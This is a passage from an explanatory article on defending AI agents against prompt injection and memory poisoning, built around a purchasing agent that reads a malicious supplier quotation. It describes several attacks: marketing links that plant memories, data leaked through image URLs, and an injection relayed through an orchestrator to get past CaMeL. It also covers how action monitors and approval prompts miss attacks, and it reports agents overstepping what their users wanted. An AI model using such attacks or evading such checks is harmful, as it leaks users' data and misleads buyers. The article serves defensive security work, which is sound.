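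But businesses were already trying to plant memories for advertising. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that it had looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts designed to influence an assistant's memory. They came from 31 real companies in fields such as finance, health, law and software.

The links were often behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing instructions to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also included whole paragraphs of marketing copy for the assistant to save. Anyone could add such a button to a website using free software, which its promoters described as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

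A document scanner is unlikely to stop this attack, because the instruction is in the link and reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it. One of the prompts asked the assistant to read a security company's PDF and remember the company as an authority on its subject. The PDF could have contained nothing malicious. A mail filter would be more likely to catch the link, and Microsoft advises security teams to search for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source".

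Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. It says results varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce reported behaviour. The sample covered only links in email, so it does not show how common such buttons are on the web.

Kasabji and Microsoft may both be right, since he was talking about attackers and the cases Microsoft found came from marketing departments. The distinction matters less to the bracket buyer, because a supplier that would never steal data might still add a button that makes the buyer's assistant recommend its products. The buyer would have no obvious reason to question the advice.

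### Approving what an agent saves

An agent that saved nothing would be immune to memory poisoning, but it would also lose the benefits of memory. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for these attacks, therefore measures how useful an agent remains as well as whether the poisoned content is saved and retrieved.

The most direct defence is for the agent to ask the user before saving anything. Suppose a company has 50 buyers, and each buyer's agent asks to save 20 notes a day. If each approval takes ten seconds, the buyers together spend nearly three hours a day on approvals, and they will probably stop reading the notes carefully.

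The security company Forcepoint proposes asking the user only about suspicious memories. As TechRadar describes it, the system gives each memory a risk score. The score rises if the text is meant to shape future behaviour or mentions an unfamiliar vendor. Payment details and security contacts also get extra weight. If a new memory contradicts an old one, the system holds it until the user decides.

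If this method held 5% of the notes for approval, the 50 buyers would have 50 approvals a day between them, which would take about eight minutes in total. It might well hold the false note about outdoor brackets, because the supplier is new and the company may already have a preferred one. But it would also hold many notes about honest new suppliers, and a buyer who doesn't know which supplier the engineers prefer could still approve the false note.

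Some entries also look harmless when the agent saves them. Using a benchmark of 1,227 cases, also called *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that checks made when a record is saved let through records that become harmful only in combination or after a trigger. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, combine a policy on what the agent may save with a second check when it retrieves a memory. They report that this reduces attack success while keeping the agent useful.

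Pulipaka and colleagues also tested defences. Some made agents less likely to save false memories, but these defences did not work reliably across models or against attackers who adapted to them.

### Labels that survive a summary

A company can label each memory with who supplied the information and how far the agent may trust it. The note about outdoor brackets would then be marked as a claim by a new supplier, and the agent could leave it out of a shortlist or tell the buyer where it came from.

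The label has to carry over when the agent combines several sources. A cautious rule gives each new entry the lowest trust score among its sources. A summary that draws on the company's own maintenance report (score 1.0) and the supplier's quotation (score 0.3) gets 0.3. Without such a rule, the supplier could raise its claim's score by getting the agent to summarise it alongside something reliable.

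But the rule can make most of the memory untrusted. Suppose the agent keeps one running summary, and each session has a 20% chance of adding outside material. After ten sessions, the chance that the summary contains some is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

The whole summary would then have a low score, including the parts that came from the buyer. Storing each fact as a separate entry avoids this but loses the connections between facts that make a summary useful.

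The labels also need protection. Some memory systems decide what an agent may do by using trust scores or an alterable record of where entries came from. Promptfoo, a company that tests AI software, lists research on these systems and classes both kinds as vulnerable. The proposed remedy permanently ties an entry's authority to its origin, so later rewriting cannot raise that authority.

### Expiry dates

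Kasabji recommends that companies review unverified memories and let them expire. With a 30-day limit, the false note about outdoor brackets would have disappeared two months before anyone asked for a shortlist.

Expiry works less well for questions that come up often. If buyers ask about brackets every week, the note can affect several answers before it expires. The supplier can also send a new quotation each month and plant the claim again. Some systems might renew an entry whenever the agent uses it, so a false memory that is used often enough would never expire.

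Expiry also removes useful information. A supplier's warning that its factory closes every August is worth remembering for a year, even if nobody has verified it. Setting expiry dates by type of information would help, but someone would then have to decide how long each type remains useful.

### Separate memories

Giving each user a separate memory stops one person from poisoning another's. MINJA depends on a shared store, so with separate memories the supplier's faulty examples would affect only the supplier's own conversations. In *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, d’Oleire Uquillas describes Princeton University research in which an agent acting for one user relied on a false memory that came from someone else's message.

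Separation does not help if the buyer's own agent reads the malicious quotation, because the false note then goes into the buyer's memory. Separating memories by task can limit the damage. For example, the agent could have access to notes from quotations when it compares offers but not when it places orders or makes payments.

Both kinds of separation make the agent less helpful. If one buyer teaches it that a supplier's prices exclude delivery, each of the other 49 has to teach it again. If the agent cannot use its notes on a quotation when it places the order, it may fail to apply a discount that the buyer negotiated.

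### Undoing the damage

Once a company discovers a false memory, deleting it may not be enough. *MemoryDojo* represents the memory after session *t* as

*M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ),

where *M*ₜ₋₁ is the memory before the session, *τ*ₜ is the record of what happened in the session, and *U* is whatever process the system uses to update the memory. Each version depends on the one before. If the agent used the false note in a shortlist and saved a summary of that shortlist, the summary repeats the supplier's claim and remains after someone deletes the note.

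Restoring a copy of the memory from before the attack removes everything derived from the note, but also all the legitimate entries saved since then. If the agent saves 20 notes a day and the company discovers the attack after 60 working days, it loses about 1,200 notes. The company also needs to know when the attack began, which is hard to determine if the original quotation is gone.

A record of which memories contributed to each new one would let the company remove only the affected entries. The record takes more storage, and the system has to keep it from the start because nobody can reliably reconstruct it afterwards.

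Microsoft advises ordinary users to look through their saved memories, delete any they don't recognise, and clear the memory from time to time. TechRadar doubts that many people will, since plenty of users never open the settings.

### Checking a memory when the agent uses it

A system can also look for false memories when they affect an answer. One way is to repeat the task without one of the memories and see whether the agent acts differently. *DriftGuard* (2026), which aims to measure how much each retrieved memory contributes to a change in behaviour, points out that this requires a separate run for every memory. With ten memories per request and 200 requests a day, the company would need 2,000 extra runs a day. The test can also fail if two notes repeat the same false claim, because removing one still leaves the agent with the other.

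Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, instead used the order of an agent's actions to detect poisoning. In the system he tested, an agent with a poisoned memory had to look up the attacker's address in its memory before emailing data there. Sessions without data theft rarely contained that sequence. But a purchasing agent might look up a supplier's address and send an email many times a day, so this check could produce frequent false alarms. The check also works only if the agent retrieves memories through a tool call that the software can observe.

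An attacker can also corrupt the memory of a defence that learns from experience. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) examines a defence that writes new security rules after it sees an attack. An attacker can stage a genuine attack that leads the defence to save a harmful rule, without writing to its memory directly. The rule blocks the original attack but also causes a lasting loss of service.

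Agents seem to resist false memories better when they can check the facts elsewhere. In *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, a Stanford University student project, Arora and Menon trained an attacker to plant believable memories that an agent would retrieve. The attacker learned to do this well, but the agent also had a tool that returned the correct value, and the agent often gave that value even after seeing the false one. The purchasing agent could likewise check the engineers' list of approved suppliers before making a shortlist, if such a list exists and suppliers cannot edit it.

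## What protects a system when the scanner misses?

A company can check a supplier's text again after the file passes the gateway, but every further check still has to recognise the attack. The company can also limit what the agent may do with outside text. These limits work against attacks nobody has seen before, but they make the agent less flexible and don't stop it from repeating a false statement.

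### Scanning again at later stages

Later checks have more to go on than the gateway scanner, but they inherit mistakes from earlier steps:

| Point of the check | New information | Inherited errors |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The buyer's question and the other passages fetched with the supplier's | Badly extracted text, and passages separated from the letterhead |
| Saving a memory | The exact note, and the session it came from | False claims the agent has already accepted |
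| Before an action | The tool, the recipient and the data about to leave | False values that the agent has copied into a permitted action |

If three checks each missed 10% of attacks and their mistakes were unrelated, only 0.1³ = 0.1% of attacks would pass all three. But if all three ran the same classifier on the same text, an attack that passed one would pass the others, and the miss rate would stay at 10%. A later check therefore helps most when it uses information the earlier ones lacked. More checks also raise more false alarms, since three unrelated checks that each flag 1% of harmless items together flag about 3%.

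Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two checks in the automatic mode of Claude Code, a programming agent. When the agent reads a file or web page, a detector scans the content and adds a warning if it looks like an attempt to take over the agent. Before a risky action, a second model decides whether to allow it. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the material the agent has read or the agent's explanations, so injected instructions can't reach it directly and the explanations can't sway its decision.

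The drawback is that the second model can't trace where the details of an action came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete a particular job, the second model can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up. A similar check on the purchasing agent would receive the account number in a payment but no record of whether it came from the company's records or the supplier's PDF.

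In Anthropic's tests, the action check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved.

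Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports better results from a later test. Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in automatic mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without automatic mode's checks, so the checks had few attacks to stop. OpenAI's equivalent made a larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. Anthropic commissioned the test, and the attacks were designed to target an older Claude model, not the checks.

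### Limiting what can leave

Like David C, OpenAI doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully solved, as Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*. The simplest way to limit the damage is to give the agent fewer permissions. OpenAI's Atlas browser has a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's passwords. OpenAI also advises users to give specific instructions instead of telling an agent to take whatever action it needs. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the rule of thumb that an attacker or a simple model error can make the agent do anything its user could ask it to do. The bracket company could let its agent draft orders but not place them, or put a limit on each order.

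But an attacker can still misuse the permissions that remain. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, an injection can leak data through a plausible email if the agent is allowed to send email at all. The purchasing agent has to write to suppliers, so the company can't remove that permission.

OpenAI's source-sink analysis looks for dangerous combinations of a source, such as an outsider's quotation, and a sink, such as a tool that sends email. The agent needs to read the quotation, so the company has to guard the email tool. According to OpenAI, most attacks on ChatGPT try to make it pass secret information from a conversation to an outsider, and its safety training stops most of them. For attacks that get past the training, a check called Safe Url detects when the agent is about to send out information from the conversation. It either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation,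 or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to try another way.

Links need such a check because a web address can carry data. An injection might get the agent to load a picture from the attacker's site, at an address ending in the company's current bracket price. The attacker could then read the price in the site's log, even though the agent never sent a message.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a test for which web addresses an agent can load automatically. A separate program collects public web addresses without access to anyone's conversations, and the agent can load an address automatically if that exact address is in the collection. An address that contains the buyer's private price almost certainly isn't in the collection, so the agent has to try a different site or the user gets a warning. This test is stricter than a list of trusted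 sites, which would not be enough because a trusted site may redirect the agent elsewhere.

Some useful links fail this test too. An OpenAI help page gives the example of a car-search link that includes the user's city. The link saves time but reveals to the car site where the user lives.

The protection also has gaps. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* warns that limited leaks may still be possible and that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check or use it. OpenAI says the check does not make a page's content trustworthy. The agent could still open a public page with false claims about a rival's brackets and repeat them to the buyer.

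### CaMeL: deciding the steps before reading the file

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025, in work for Google DeepMind. It builds on an earlier proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to separate the model that chooses actions from the model that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the method in detail. If the buyer asks the agent to compare three bracket quotations and email the result back, it works like this:

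1. A planning model receives the buyer's request and a description of the available tools, but not the quotations. It writes a short program that opens the three files, extracts the prices and delivery times, sorts them and emails the buyer.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the results in variables that the planning model never sees.
3. When the program needs a price, the interpreter gives the quotation to a second model, called the quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
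4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code uses these records to allow or deny the call.

In mathematical terms, the plan is

*p* = *P*(*u*, *e*),

where *P* is the planning model, *u* the user's request and *e* the tool descriptions. The untrusted text *d* is not one of the inputs. It can affect the values in the program and which of the program's existing branches the interpreter follows, but it cannot add a step. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property control-flow integrity.

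The supplier's request to return a form therefore doesn't change what the agent does. The program sends only one email, to the buyer, and nothing in the quotation can make it send another.

A fixed plan is not enough when a value from the file decides where the system sends something. If the buyer says "reply to the supplier", the quarantined model might take the address from the quotation, where an attacker could have put a different one. The policy in the fifth step can require the address to come from the buyer or the company's records.

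### How well CaMeL works

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents work together. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it separately. The researchers did not turn on any data policies, so the improvement came from the fixed plans alone.

They also built an attack that got past these plans. An orchestrator, an agent that gives work to other agents, had to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. It got the applicants' details from a database agent, and one of the entries contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator and the database agent kept to their plans. But the orchestrator put the summary into its request to a notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as its user's instructions and added the email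 to its plan.

The fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, so the receiving agent's planner never reads the data. It reduced the attack success rate to 0.0%, but the agents completed fewer tasks. The loss was modest for the strongest models. Claude Code's automatic mode handles the same problem by checking a task when one agent hands it to another.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL without any attacks. Using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, it completed 49 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. CaMeL's policies blocked at least 17 of the others, and at least 22 failed because the program the model wrote did not do what the user had asked. The researchers did not test the same model without CaMeL, so the results don't show how many tasks it would have completed on its own. A better planning model would probably write fewer faulty programs, but the policies would still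 apply to its programs.

CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, checks the whole program before running any of it. If a company required finance department approval before every payment, CaMeLoT would reject a program without that step. It would also send the planning model a description of the problem so that the model could write a new program. CaMeLoT completed 51 of the 97 tasks. It can't check facts that become known only while the program runs, such as who has access to a shared file, so CaMeL handles those checks.

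### FIDES: labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system from Microsoft researchers that lets the agent choose its next step as it goes. FIDES attaches two provenance labels to each piece of data. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it.

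When the agent combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result is untrusted if either piece is. The people who may read it are

readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*),

meaning only those who could read both. If the buyer and the engineers may read a drawing, and the buyer and the supplier may read a quotation, only the buyer may read a text based on both.

Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against two rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if everything that led to it is trusted, and it may send data only to people on the list of readers. These checks don't require detecting whether the quotation contains an attack.

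Under these rules, an agent that reads a quotation can no longer do much, because its whole context becomes untrusted. FIDES therefore puts untrusted text in variables, as CaMeL does, and the planning model sees only their names. It can ask a quarantined model about the contents and restrict the answer to a fixed set of options. A choice from *n* options carries at most

log₂ *n*

bits of information, which is one bit for a yes or no and three bits for a choice from eight. An attacker can't fit a new instruction into one bit, so a company might let such an answer influence an action. The answer can still be wrong, though.

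Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without the restriction on answers. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules turned off, and none with the rules on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring had counted three with the rules on, but the researchers inspected each one and rejected it. Their corrections excluded attacks that changed only the agent's text, so a score of zero does not mean that every answer was accurate.

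The table shows how many tasks each agent completed when there was no attack:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The variables let the agent complete some of the tasks that the rules had blocked, except in travel, where the rules didn't reduce the ordinary agent's completion rate and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Both models are now old, and newer ones should make fewer mistakes with the variables.

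Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents (Microsoft, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). In Microsoft's example, an agent reads a public bug report containing a planted instruction to post the contents of a secret file in a public comment. FIDES lets the agent open the file, but then marks the agent's context as private and blocks the comment. Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on experimental support for FIDES in Copilot CLI, a programming agent.

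### The bracket supplier's attacks

The purchasing agent would fare as follows with CaMeL or FIDES. These outcomes follow from how the designs work and not from a test:

| Attack | What the design blocks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Visible request to return a form | Sending the company's figures to the supplier | The agent may report the supplier's terms wrongly |
| The same request in a picture | The same, if only the quarantined model sees the picture | The agent may read a false price or measurement |
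| False rust claim in a retrieved passage | An automatic order, if the rules require a trusted choice of supplier | The agent may recommend the wrong brackets |
| False note in memory | An automatic order, if the note has kept its label | The agent may leave rivals off the shortlist |

These designs need no special treatment for images, because they label the whole file as untrusted, whatever it contains. That covers faint letters, text that appears only after the image is shrunk, and pixel changes that contain no words. But an agent that works from screenshots has to see the screen to choose its next click, so its planning model would have to look at untrusted images. The designs would then either lose their protection or block most of the agent's actions.

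The rust claim gets through because the buyer asked for an answer and the agent gave one. CaMeL and FIDES do not judge whether a passage is true. A label could show the buyer that the claim came from a new supplier, and voting across passages might outweigh it if there are enough accurate ones.

A poisoned memory is more dangerous if the software adds saved notes directly to the planning model's instructions. The note about the engineers' preferred supplier would then look like trusted background, much as the job applicants' summary did to the notification agent. Microsoft's framework treats a tool's output as trusted and public unless a developer labels it, so forgetting to label a memory tool's output would have the same effect. With a correct label, the note could still influence a shortlist but could not trigger an order. Approving notes or restoring an earlier memory is still useful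 for removing the false claim.

A false price can cost money even when the software follows every rule. Suppose the supplier charges $4.60 per bracket and a rival charges $4.40, but text in the supplier's picture leads the quarantined model to report $4.10. The agent ranks the supplier first and emails the comparison to the buyer, exactly as planned. If the buyer orders 10,000 brackets at the supplier's real price, the company pays

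10,000 × ($4.60 − $4.40) = $2,000

more than it needed to. A rule that accepted only trusted prices would prevent this, but it would also reject every honest quotation from an outside supplier. An ordinary accounting check might catch the error later, because the invoice would not match the price on the order.

### Do people read what they approve?

When a rule blocks an action, the software can let the user decide. According to Nolan, Atlas has a Watch mode that requires confirmation for sensitive actions such as messages and payments. The user may have information the software lacks, such as whether the buyer has already agreed to share the company's figures.

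But people who get many such requests may stop reading them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests. This isn't proof of carelessness by itself, because most of the commands were probably safe. But by June 2026, almost half of the command-line version's active users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

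Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding project. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 143, or 13.6%, rejected the command, while Claude Code's automatic check blocked 937, or 89%. The testers caught six commands that the automatic check missed, so using both would have raised the total only to 943.

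The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was replacing permission requests with automatic checks. Still, the number of requests seemed to matter, since testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

People pay more attention to some decisions than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some probably reject a plan only because they want a better one, but they must have read enough of it to object.

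The purchasing agent should therefore request approval rarely, and each request should show what the agent would send and where the address came from. FIDES can help with both because it requests approval only when an action breaks a rule, and its labels record where the data came from. Microsoft admits that these requests are still coarse and wants better ways to explain why approval is needed.

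### The case against strict designs

Sometimes the user wants the agent to follow a document's instructions, as the bracket buyer does on Thursday. CaMeL could write a program to complete and return the form, because the buyer has named those steps. If the buyer instead said "do whatever the supplier needs", the planning model would have to choose the steps without reading the file that lists them.

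Costa and colleagues found the same problem in AgentDojo. Many of its banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. FIDES blocked most of these tasks, as its rules required. In banking and Slack, more than 40% of tasks depended on what the agent found in the data, compared with 5% in office work and 10% in travel. How much a strict design limits an agent therefore depends heavily on the job.

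A fixed plan also makes unexpected situations harder to handle. If a quotation's prices are in a separate attachment, an ordinary agent can open it, but CaMeL can do so only if the program already includes that step. Otherwise, the buyer would have to make a new request. To avoid this, the planning model would have to prepare for many possibilities in advance.

FIDES can adapt more easily, but once untrusted text enters the agent's context, the agent stays restricted for the rest of the run unless the software removes that text. Querying the quarantined model also takes extra time and computing power.

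The labels also take work to set up. Microsoft offers software that adds them to existing tools, but for each tool a developer has to describe the output, write a function that passes on the labels, and write or choose a rule. For an agent with 30 tools, that is 90 tasks, some of them small.

A wrong label can remove the protection without anyone noticing. For example, GitHub's experimental labels treat files from private projects as trusted. If an employee saved the supplier's quotation in a private project, the quotation would get the same label as the company's own files.

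Microsoft recommends FIDES for agents that read outside content and have powerful tools, such as tools that send email or spend money. It suggests an ordinary agent when the worst outcome is a wrong answer. By that standard, an agent that only compares quotations doesn't need FIDES, although a wrong answer could still lead the buyer to choose the wrong brackets.
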